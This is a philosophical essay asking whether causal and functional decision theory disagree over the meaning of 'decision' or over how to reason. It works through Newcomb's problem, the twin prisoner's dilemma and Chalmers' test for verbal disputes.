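# Is the dispute between causal and logical decision theory about the word "decision" or about how best to reason?

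## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of maximising

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what will come of her options. Most decision theorists agree that she should take the option with the greatest expected utility. Utility measures how much she wants an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theorists disagree about how to work out those probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational choice is the available act with the best expected causal consequences. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a newer family of views on which an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of the algorithm she runs, wherever anything computes that algorithm. The two views lead to the same act in most everyday choices, but to different acts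 in a group of puzzles descended from one that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives one version of Newcomb's problem, roughly as follows. An agent stands in front of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time forecast her choice. If the predictor forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it put the million in that box; otherwise it left the box empty. The predictor has since gone away, and nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain. She knows all of this. For the calculations below, we assume that she wants only money and that each dollar is worth one unit of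 utility to her.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. New papers on the puzzle keep appearing, including *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

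### Expected utility

A student reasons that she should not study for an exam because she will have less fun if she studies, whether she passes or fails. But studying also makes her more likely to pass. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns a utility of 1 to passing without fun, −8 to failing without fun, 5 to passing with fun and −2 to failing with fun. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

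The general formula, in a notation close to that of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is a sum over the possible states of the world *s*:

> Expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*s* if *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

P(*s* if *a*) is the probability of state *s* if the agent does *a*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state. In the exam case, studying is evidence of a pass and also helps cause one, so the student gets the same answer on any sensible reading of "if". In Newcomb's problem the readings give different answers, because taking one box goes with a full box 99% of the time but does nothing to fill it.

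### Setting the act

Causal decision theorists read the "if" as a matter of influence. The tidiest way to write this down borrows a device from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and then performs an intervention on it: one sets a variable by hand, cuts it off from its usual causes, and sees what follows from it. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting the variable X to the value x. One recalculates everything downstream of X and leaves the rest as it was. In these terms *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophical paper that compares the rival theories, gives the formula for CDT as

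> CDT: U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(Act = *a*)) × U(*a*, *s*)

For Newcomb's problem the diagram begins with the agent's predisposition, the settled facts about her that the predictor studied. One arrow runs from the predisposition to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act together fix the payoff. Setting the act by hand cuts the arrow that leads into it from the predisposition, and after that no path connects the act with the contents of the box. So if the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is *p*, it stays at *p* when she imagines one-boxing and also when she imagines two-boxing. In dollars:

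> One-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × 1,000,000
>
> Two-boxing: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the causal theorist can be sure of this without any view about the predictor's skill. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the same point without a formula. Suppose the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants her to do well. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. Since the agent already knows what a better-informed friend would advise, she can act on that advice without hearing it, even if no such friend exists.

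### Setting the output of the algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the causal diagram as an account of what causes what, but they deny that a chooser should keep track only of causes. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, so will the other, barring a fault, because both displays depend on the answer to the same sum. Two events are logically dependent when both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not either causes the other. (Their paper uses the term "subjunctive dependence", which also includes ordinary causal dependence as a special case.) Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, imagining that the Paris one is green is no reason to imagine that the Tokyo one is green too.

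Newcomb's agent and her predictor stand, on this account, much as the two calculators do. The agent reaches her choice by way of a decision function, a fixed rule that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. A predictor who has studied her and is nearly always right has, in effect, a working model of that function. Functional decision theory (FDT), the member of the LDT family that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, therefore keeps Pearl's operation and moves it one step back:

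> FDT: U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(FDT(P, G) = *a*)) × U(*a*, *s*)

The variable FDT(P, G) stands for the output of the agent's decision function when it runs on her probabilities P and her diagram G. The diagram now has arrows for logical dependence as well as causation, and two arrows leave this variable, one to the act and one to the prediction. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sums up the change with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

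When the agent sets the output to one-boxing, her model shows her taking one box and, with probability 0.99, shows that box full. When she sets it to two-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01. In dollars again:

> One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
>
> Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The result also holds for less accurate predictors. Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. One-boxing is then worth *q* × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − *q* × 1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when *q* × 2,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, which happens once accuracy exceeds 50.05%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

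A predictor's good record alone is not enough to make an FDT agent take one box. In one variant in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor bases its prediction on eye colour alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this sees that the prediction does not depend on the output of her decision function, so she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

FDT's inventors acknowledge a gap in its formula. If a function returns one-boxing on a certain input, it does so of mathematical necessity, so an agent who imagines it returning two-boxing is imagining something impossible, like 6288 + 1048 coming to some other number. Pearl worked out how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for diagrams of logical dependence. The critical essay *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that the theory lacks its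 details without an account of how to compute probabilities under an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, on the explanatory website Arbital, adds that many discussions of CDT also took causal counterfactuals for granted. That seems a fair defence in Newcomb's problem, where everyone can see which arrows the diagram should have, but it is weaker for a human being whose decision function nobody has written down.

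### Where the figures differ

The two calculations are more alike than their opposite advice suggests. The CDT sums allow any value of *p*, but an agent who knows how she will choose should set *p* to match the predictor's record. That means 0.01 if she expects to take both boxes and 0.99 if she expects to take one. Substituting these values gives:

| | CDT, agent expects to two-box | CDT, agent expects to one-box | FDT |
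|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one-boxing | $10,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | $11,000 | $991,000 | $11,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory (CDT) and FDT assign the same value to the option an agent is about to take and differ only about the one she is about to reject. If she is about to take both boxes, both theories value that choice at $11,000, but CDT values taking one box at $10,000 and FDT values it at $990,000. If she is about to take one box, both theories value that choice at $990,000, but CDT values taking both at $991,000 and FDT values it at $11,000.

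So the two theories differ only over a counterfactual, namely what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal view that someone who takes one box would have done better by taking both, even if the predictor never errs. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this, arguing that for the agent to have taken both boxes, her decision function would have had to return a different output, and the predictor would then very probably have left the opaque box empty.

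Causal theorists often appeal to dominance, the principle that one should not pick an option when another is better in every state of the world. Two-boxing is better whether the opaque box is full or empty. But that comparison holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, which is already the causal way of imagining the alternatives. If one instead holds fixed the match between prediction and act, one-boxing is better. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every method of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot serve as a neutral test. A causal theorist could probably dispute this only by arguing directly for the causal counterfactuals.

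### The same split between two copies

The same kind of problem can arise without a predictor, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two exact copies of one agent sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Each knows that the other reasons just as she does. The table shows one copy's payoffs, using Yudkowsky and Soares's figures.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
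|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under CDT, the agent evaluates each option as an intervention on her own act. Her act has no causal effect on her copy's, so her credence *p* that the copy cooperates is the same for both options. Cooperating is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects. Her copy reasons the same way and also defects, and each of them leaves with $1,000.

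Under FDT, the agent intervenes on the output of the function that she and her copy both run. This fixes both acts at once, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which pays each player $1,000,000, and mutual defection, which pays each $1,000. She therefore cooperates, and so does her copy. If the other player were a stranger whose choice had no logical dependence on hers, her diagram would lack the extra arrow, the FDT sum would reduce to the CDT sum, and she would defect.

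The figures in this table are those of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's act in place of the contents of the opaque box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem for each player. In the version with copies, the source of the dependence is clear because the same program runs twice. It is less clear when the players are merely alike. FDT then needs some measure of how similar two algorithms must be before their outputs vary together, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that no full theory of this exists.

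### Who developed the theories

CDT grew out of responses to Nozick. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that one should weigh outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if I took one box, the opaque box would be full". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Brian Skyrms, Lewis and James Joyce developed further versions, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. LDT came out of online discussions around 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky summarised timeless decision theory that year in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and gave a full account in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* started updateless decision theory, in which an agent compares the consequences of her algorithm's possible outputs without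 first updating her probabilities on what she has observed. FDT followed in 2017. Arbital groups these theories as one family with a common principle. They differ over how to work out what depends on the algorithm's output, and over whether the agent picks single acts or a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation she might meet. Evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT's older rival, differs from both CDT and LDT by using the ordinary conditional probability of outcomes given acts, so the best act is the one the agent would be gladdest to learn she had done. An evidential theorist one-boxes, by the same calculation as FDT. But suppose a gene makes people fond of chewing gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses, while gum itself gives a little protection. On the simplest reading of EDT, she gives up gum because chewing it would be bad news about her genes. CDT and FDT agents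 go on chewing, because the gene doesn't depend on their acts or on the outputs of their decision functions.

### One question or two

Causal and functional decision theorists both use the expected-utility formula, and they agree that the agent's choice sends no signal into the past, that the predictor is reliable, and that people who take one box usually leave richer. Joyce has described decision theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", and Yudkowsky and Soares quote him to support their claim that FDT is a cousin of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the two theories' formulas differ only in the variable that the agent sets.

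But Yudkowsky and Soares also assign each theory a different question. A CDT agent asks which of her physical acts would cause the best outcome, and an FDT agent asks which output of her decision procedure would. Taken at face value, this means the $10,000 and $990,000 figures for one-boxing do not conflict. The smaller is what the agent would get if her hand took one box and everything upstream of her hand stayed as it was. The larger is what she would get if the function that both she and the predictor's model compute returned one-boxing. Someone could accept both figures and think the remaining dispute is over whether "decision" means the movement of the hand or the output of the function.

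One reason to think the dispute is more than verbal is that the agent must take either one box or two, and each camp claims to know which. Yudkowsky thought that the older split between causal and evidential theorists was also more than verbal, because the two sides had formalised different algorithms for choosing. CDT and FDT are different algorithms too, but that does not quite settle the matter, since two algorithms may differ because they solve different problems. One might then compare how well they serve the people who use them, which is roughly the approach the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano would take. However, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) points out that decision theorists often don't state what performing well would mean. This leaves open whether the two calculations answer the same question differently or answer different questions.

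## What the word "decision" can refer to

Someone who says that the agent in Newcomb's problem should decide to take one box could be referring to the movement of the agent's hand, the answer her reasoning returns, a general rule she follows, or the kind of person she was when the predictor examined her. In ordinary life these match, so people don't need to specify which they mean. But they are at different points in the causal diagram, so intervening on one does not always have the same results as intervening on another.

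### Four places in the diagram

The physical act is the event of her hand taking one box or both. It affects only the payoff. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, an online essay, describes an imagined miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, and an intervention on the physical act is similar. Causal theorists can use interventions without believing in miracles or uncaused choices, because an intervention only separates what an act causes from what merely accompanies it.

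The agent type is at the other end of the diagram. In the online discussion *Why one-box?*, the person who started the thread, a sympathiser with both camps, defines it as whatever the predictor based its prediction on, such as the agent's brain state at the time. This is the "predisposition" of the earlier diagram at a particular time, which is in the past when the agent meets the boxes. The same person defines a decision, by contrast, as "a proposition that the agent can make true or false at will".

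The output of the decision algorithm is harder to place, because it isn't an event. The sum 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 whether or not anyone calculates it, and the fact that a function returns one-boxing on a certain input likewise has no date or location. In FDT's diagram, the output is above both the act and the prediction. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the supposition a little differently, with the FDT agent asking what would happen if the right choice according to FDT were one option or the other. Read literally, this supposition sets the verdict of the theory, which would affect everyone who follows it, and not only the output of one agent's function. The difference doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because only the agent and the predictor's model of her compute the answer.

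A policy has one entry for each situation the agent might meet. In the standard problem she learns nothing before she chooses, so her policy has one entry, and setting it is the same as setting the output. Setting the policy and setting the output differ in the transparent version, where she can see into both boxes. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that she would take only that box if she saw it full. So the prediction depends on her policy's entry for seeing the second box full, a situation she may never face.

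If the prediction depends on the act itself, an agent can make even the best predictor wrong. Suppose she resolves to take one box exactly when the million is missing. If the predictor expects one-boxing and fills the box, she takes both. If it expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty, she takes one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this problem by making every accurate prediction depend on the agent's rule for choosing, so the diagram contains no loop.

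### One method, applied four times

Now apply the causal theorist's own method, "intervene and maximise", to each of the four. For Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, and with *p* again as the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, it gives:

| What the agent sets | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical act | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
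| Output of the algorithm | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Policy | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Agent type | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Of the four meanings, only the physical act leads to two-boxing, because only it has no path to the prediction. This is awkward for anyone who thinks Newcomb's problem shows a fault in CDT's method. In *Why one-box?*, the person who started the discussion points out that CDT would take one box if the agent's decision and her type were the same thing. This raises the question of why one-boxers ask for a new decision theory rather than a new theory of what a decision is.

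One reply is that an agent's decision and her type are distinct but not independent. She can't be a two-boxer for the purposes of the prediction and then take one box, so causal decision theory relies on an impossible case when it changes the act and holds the type fixed. Defenders of two-boxing agree that taking both boxes entails having been a two-boxing type, but deny that the decision and the type are the same thing. In their view, the agent's type determines whether she gets the million and her decision determines whether she gets the thousand, and she has no control over what her type was yesterday.

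I think that answer is enough against the agent-type reading, at least as advice, because telling someone in front of the boxes to have been a different person last week doesn't help her much. It is less clearly enough against the output reading, because a function's output is not an event that happened last week. An FDT agent works out what her function returns, without trying to change her past brain state, and both her action and the predictor's model match that output.

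### Two changes to causal decision theory

MacDermott and colleagues give a precise version of this idea. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her decision rule. With only one choice to make, her rule and her policy are the same thing. The mechanism behind the prediction is the predictor's method of forecasting, and an arrow runs to it from the agent's rule because the predictor's forecasts track that rule. In words, the two theories then calculate:

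> CDT: the expected utility given do(Act = *a*) and given what the agent has observed
>
> FDT: the expected utility given do(Rule = *r*)

On this account, FDT is CDT except that the agent chooses a rule instead of an act and uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one.

Choosing a rule also makes the calculation updateless, meaning that it ignores what the agent has seen. In transparent Newcomb, a CDT agent who sees the million treats it as settled whatever she does, so she takes both boxes. But the predictor will usually have foreseen that, so before she looks, her expected takings are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent whose rule is to leave the thousand behind when she sees the million, and to take it when she doesn't, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A causal theorist who counts the rule as the thing chosen could get this second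 figure without any talk of logic, since the predictor's forecast physically depends on the agent's rule.

Taking "decision" to mean the agent's rule rather than her act does not settle what she does when she faces her twin. Suppose that two machines hold the same source code and each compiles it into a running program. Intervening on one machine's rule could mean changing the compiled program on that machine alone. The other machine would carry on as before, so the agent defects, just as she does when she sets only her act. It could also mean supposing that the source code compiles differently on every machine. Both programs then change together, so she cooperates.

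The diagrams differ accordingly. Under physical causation the shared source code is a common cause of the two rules, and neither rule affects the other. Under logical causation, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to her twin's. MacDermott and colleagues work out what happens when an agent adopts one change without the other, and the results separate the two changes neatly:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
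|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| CDT choosing a rule | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT that updates on what it sees | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

So the twins' case is less like the boxes case than it appears from their matching payoffs. The predictor has studied the agent, which gives a causal theorist a physical link between the agent and the prediction. There is no such link between the twins, because no one has studied either of them. Treating the decision as a choice of agent type doesn't help the causal theorist there either, unless she considers a time before the copying, when a change to the original would have passed to both copies.

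Some of these readings also correspond to experiments one could run. To learn the effects of an act, one could recruit many agents like oneself, assign them one box or two at random in a way the predictor can't foresee, and record what they earn. The two-boxers would earn $1,000 more on average. To learn the effects of a rule, one could assign rules at random before the predictor looked. The one-boxers would then average about $990,000 and the two-boxers about $11,000. Both camps could accept both results. But MacDermott and colleagues concede that no one can say, even in principle, how to run such a trial for a logical intervention, since no experimenter can make the same source code compile differently everywhere.

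The words "before the predictor looked" also matter to the physical version of the rule, because a rule the agent adopts today cannot physically affect yesterday's forecast. If "rule" means something physical, then the rule that earns the million is the one she already had, which is the same thing as her agent type. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) accepts this and recommends committing oneself now, in general terms, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. That works well for future predictors, but it does not help an agent whose predictor made its forecast before she had thought about the matter, and hers is the case where FDT's undated output makes a difference.

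### One diagram or two

The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford reached a more deflationary conclusion by a different route. (Benford had written papers with Newcomb, who told him he would just take the one box, because why fight a God-like being?) Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are answering questions about two different games. They use only two variables, the choice and the prediction. A Bayes net is a diagram that shows how to build up the joint probability of several variables from simpler pieces, and two variables allow two ways of doing it:

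> P(choice, prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction | choice)
>
> P(choice, prediction) = P(prediction) × P(choice | prediction)

Their one-boxer, Fearful, plays a game in which he sets P(choice) and the predictor sets P(prediction | choice), which is its accuracy. Their two-boxer, Realist, plays a game in which the predictor sets P(prediction) and he sets P(choice | prediction). Realist can't see the prediction, so he makes this probability the same for either one. Each maximises expected utility correctly in his own game.

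The two games can't both be going on. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and the agent takes each option half the time. Then she takes both boxes in 99% of the cases where the predictor expected it and in 1% of the cases where it didn't. Her choice therefore depends statistically on the prediction, but Realist requires the two to be independent. Wolpert and Benford prove that for any accuracy above one half, they can be independent only if the agent is certain to take one box or certain to take both. The conflict doesn't depend on the predictor being perfect, and they think it doesn't depend on free will or causality either. Newcomb's question doesn't specify which game is being played and is "therefore not properly posed".

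I doubt that this dissolves the problem as completely as they suggest. The exceptions in their proof include the agent causal theorists recommend, who is certain to take both boxes. Her behaviour fits both Realist's requirement and the predictor's 99% record. A conflict arises only when we imagine her taking only one box and try to keep both the prediction and the predictor's accuracy unchanged. The CDT and FDT figures showed the same disagreement about the option she rejects.

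The conflict also depends on having only two variables, the act and the prediction. If we add the agent's rule as a third, a single diagram can represent both operations using the same beliefs about the world. Setting the act makes it independent of the prediction, as Realist wants, and setting the rule makes the prediction follow the rule, as Fearful wants.

A causal theorist will also object that Wolpert and Benford's formalism can't distinguish watching a choice from forecasting it, so it can hardly show that it is irrelevant whether the agent's act causes the prediction. Wolpert and Benford say that their analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor simply watches the agent choose. But in that case her act causes the prediction, and CDT recommends taking one box. The defender of two-boxing in *Why one-box?* likewise says that if a predictor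 scans the agent's brain and her decision influences the scan, she should one-box.

### What counts as the agent

If both interventions make sense in one diagram, we still need to know which one an agent performs when she decides. Some of FDT's supporters think this depends on what she takes herself to be. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and of the funder Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Scott Garrabrant sorts decision theories by whether the agent regards herself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether she evaluates options causally (as in CDT) or by conditional probability (as in EDT), and whether she updates on what she observes. These three distinctions give eight possible positions. CDT combines the physical view of the agent with causal evaluation and updating. Garrabrant thinks the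 claim about algorithms is central to FDT, and that most decision theorists haven't considered it.

His colleague Abram Demski would divide the question about algorithms further. An agent might think of herself as one instance, and evaluate that instance's act; as all her instances, and evaluate the act for all of them at once; or as a policy. These correspond closely to the act, the output and the policy. Demski adds that someone who identifies with all her instances may get Newcomb's problem right and still be confused by the transparent version, because she hasn't learned to think in terms of policies. He also says that an agent can't change her whole algorithm, though she does control the map from inputs to outputs that it implements. MacDermott and colleagues prefer six positions to eight. They argue that an evidential theorist doesn't need the question about algorithms, because evidence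 about what she does here and now is also evidence about what agents like her do in similar situations.

A critic on LessWrong, the forum where much of LDT developed, used the grid against FDT. The critic argued that if FDT and CDT differ on what an agent is, they also differ on what the decision problem is, because every decision problem includes an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would then be wrong to compare the two theories by how much they win. We should first settle what agents are, and then compare only theories that share that answer. Within the algorithmic view, FDT differs from an ordinary causal theory only in being updateless. Updating plays no part in the twins' problem, so all of FDT's advantage there comes from its picture of the agent.

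The critic invents genetic decision theory to show how little such an advantage proves. On this theory an agent is her genetic material, so any two people with the same genes are one agent. If identical twins who accept the theory face each other in the prisoner's dilemma, each reasons that her sister will do whatever she does, because they are the same agent. The choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000, and she cooperates. Judged by its own standard, the theory beats CDT by $999,000, but nobody would take this as a reason to believe that she is her genes.

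The obvious reply is that the genetic theory makes a factual mistake, because identical twins who grow up together sometimes choose differently. If a genetic decision theorist is paired with a twin sister who follows CDT, she will cooperate, her sister will defect, and she will leave with nothing. Exact copies running the same program would make the same choice. The critic agrees that the genetic picture is bad, but says this is because it is inaccurate, and that the algorithmic picture should also be judged by its accuracy and not by how much money people would make by adopting it.

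Each side seems partly right. The reply shows that pictures of the agent can be tested, so the choice between them is not arbitrary. But the test measures how well the twins' choices match, and a causal theorist already believes that her exact copy's choice will match her own. She still holds the copy's choice constant when she compares her options, and observing the copy cannot show her that she shouldn't.

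However, FDT does not require the copies to be one person. If it did, the agent should count the money in both rooms, which comes to $2,000,000 for cooperation and $2,000 for defection. The agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation counts only her own million. She and the CDT agent have the same payoff table and the same selfish aim, and they know the same facts about the other room. They disagree about what varies with her choice, but they still have much more of the problem in common than the critic allows. Whether anyone can judge neutrally which of them does better is a separate question.

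The match also comes in degrees. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asks how to estimate the number of extra votes one's own vote brings a candidate if similar people decide similarly. Demski would look at how strongly the decisions correlate. He thinks the answer for voting is usually close to one, since a person who lets such arguments sway her vote belongs to a very small group of voters.

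Schmied's *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) raises the question of identity in a different case. A near-perfect predictor threatens to publish an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat leaves the predictor slightly worse off, and it would have made the threat only if it predicted that she would pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, even though she has already received the threat and had no chance to commit beforehand. Schmied sees three ways to make sense of refusing. She might be protecting versions of herself in other branches of reality, she might be making it the case that the threat never happened, or she might be an abstract computation that is not yet sure which world it is in. All three are claims about what exists, and he complains that the FDT paper says it needs none. Wei Dai answers that his first post on updateless decision theory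 was open about this, since it described the decision-maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs.

This objection is strong when one of the agent's options contradicts something she has already seen, as refusal nearly does here. It is much weaker in the original Newcomb's problem and the case of the twins, because both outcomes that FDT compares are consistent with everything she has observed, and she can treat the output as something she is still working out.

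### Saying "I am both copies"

A causal theorist might hope to reach the same choices by keeping the physical act as her meaning of "decision" and changing her mind about who performs it. Suppose the predictor works by running a perfect simulation of her. The simulated agent can't tell that she is simulated, so the agent should give some probability, say one half, to being the simulation. Suppose too that, whichever she is, she cares only about how much the real agent takes home. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the box, and the real agent ends up $1,000,000 richer whatever the real agent does. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. On average:

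> Advantage of one-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

So CDT recommends one box, and every arrow in the diagram is an ordinary causal one.

But this argument fails if each version cares only about herself and the predictor switches the simulation off as soon as it has chosen. The simulated agent then gets nothing either way, and two-boxing comes out ahead by $500. The argument also fails if the predictor based its prediction on her genes or on the records of people like her, since she would have no reason to suspect that she was inside the prediction.

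Being unsure which twin she is doesn't give her a reason to cooperate under CDT, because each twin wants money for herself and so should defect whichever one she is. Their choices also don't need this uncertainty in order to match. If one twin wears a blue hat and the other a red hat, and each knows which twin she is, their choices will match as well as before, as long as the hats don't affect how they reason.

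A causal theorist could justify cooperating by saying that she is both copies, but she would give up what made her theory causal. Her act would then consist of two movements in two rooms, and an intervention on it would set both. Neither movement affects the other, so if she sets them together because one program produces both, she has adopted the FDT agent's intervention, whatever she calls it. Saying that she is both copies also becomes strained when the copies want different things. If one would spend the money on a hospital and the other on a casino, they are hardly a single agent, yet they might still reason in the same way about whether to cooperate.

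### A hand that moves by itself

So far the agent has always done what she concluded she should do. A commenter in *Why one-box?* describes a case in which agents choose by pressing one button or two, but muscle spasms can make them press a button they did not intend to. The predictor foresees the spasms as accurately as everything else, so a convinced two-boxer whose spasm makes her take only one box will get the million. The commenter concludes that the predictor forecasts the decision itself and not the agent's disposition, and that one-boxing pays regardless of how one comes to do it.

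If a decision is a physical act, the conclusion follows, since the predictor forecasts the press and the agent is paid for it. But then a spasm is a decision, and advice about decisions would include advice to have a spasm. Causal theorists presumably mean an act that the agent's deliberation controls. There is a similar problem if "decision" refers to the agent type. If the type covers everything that the predictor uses, it must include the nerves in the agent's arm, and the best type might be a committed two-boxer whose arm happens to twitch the right way.

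Taking "decision" to mean the output of the algorithm gives a more sensible result. When a spasm moves her hand, the prediction depends on her muscles and not on what her decision function returns, much as it depended on eye colour in the variant with blue-eyed agents. Suppose that spasms occur with probability *s* regardless of what she is thinking, and that the predictor is 99% accurate with or without them. Her output makes a difference only when there is no spasm, so one-boxing is worth (1 − *s*) × $979,000 more on average. With an even chance of a spasm, that is $489,500. If she knows that a spasm is coming, her output makes no difference to the money, and FDT doesn't favour either option. Taking "decision" to mean the setting of her policy gives the same figures, because her policy doesn't affect how a spasm moves her hand.

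The same discussion defines a decision as something the agent can make true or false at will. Under that definition, the involuntary press isn't a decision, even though the predictor foresaw it and it determined her winnings. So a decision can't be defined as whatever the predictor predicts, by a one-boxer, or as whatever the hand does, by a two-boxer.

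## Whether the dispute survives when the word "decision" is removed

If causal and functional theorists mean different things by "decision", they may not disagree. The usual illustration comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves round too, always facing him with the trunk between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. The onlookers agree about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so their dispute ends once they separate the two meanings.

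In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence, and partly verbal when it arises only partly from that. The parties need not mean different things. If all the onlookers intend "go round" in whatever sense other English speakers give it, some of them are mistaken about English, but they are still arguing about a word. So a survey of how decision theorists use "decision" might show that one camp uses it wrongly, without showing that the camps disagree about anything else. Chalmers adds that whether a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on what else the people arguing about it agree on. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do seems to be to declare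 it over.

### How to test for a verbal dispute

Chalmers's test for a verbal dispute is to ban the contested word and look for a disagreement that the parties can still state without it, and whose resolution would help to settle the original dispute. If they find one, and it is not itself verbal, the original dispute was about more than the word. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably only about the word. Suppose two people disagree about whether free will is compatible with determinism. With "free will" banned, they may find that they still disagree about whether people in a deterministic world are morally responsible for what they do. Or they may agree about exactly how responsible people would be, in which case they were only arguing about whether that much responsibility deserves the name "free will". When each side has its own definition, Chalmers suggests giving the definitions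 separate labels, such as "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" for the ability to originate one's choices, and then looking for a disagreement about either.

LessWrong has a similar practice, which comes from Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008). Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes acoustic vibrations, Barry says that nobody has an auditory experience, and they no longer disagree. If they disagree about whether Socrates will die after drinking hemlock, banning words doesn't resolve the disagreement, because they expect to see different things. Yudkowsky warns against replacing a banned word with a new one that means the same thing. For arguments about free will, he would also ban "choose", "act" and "decide".

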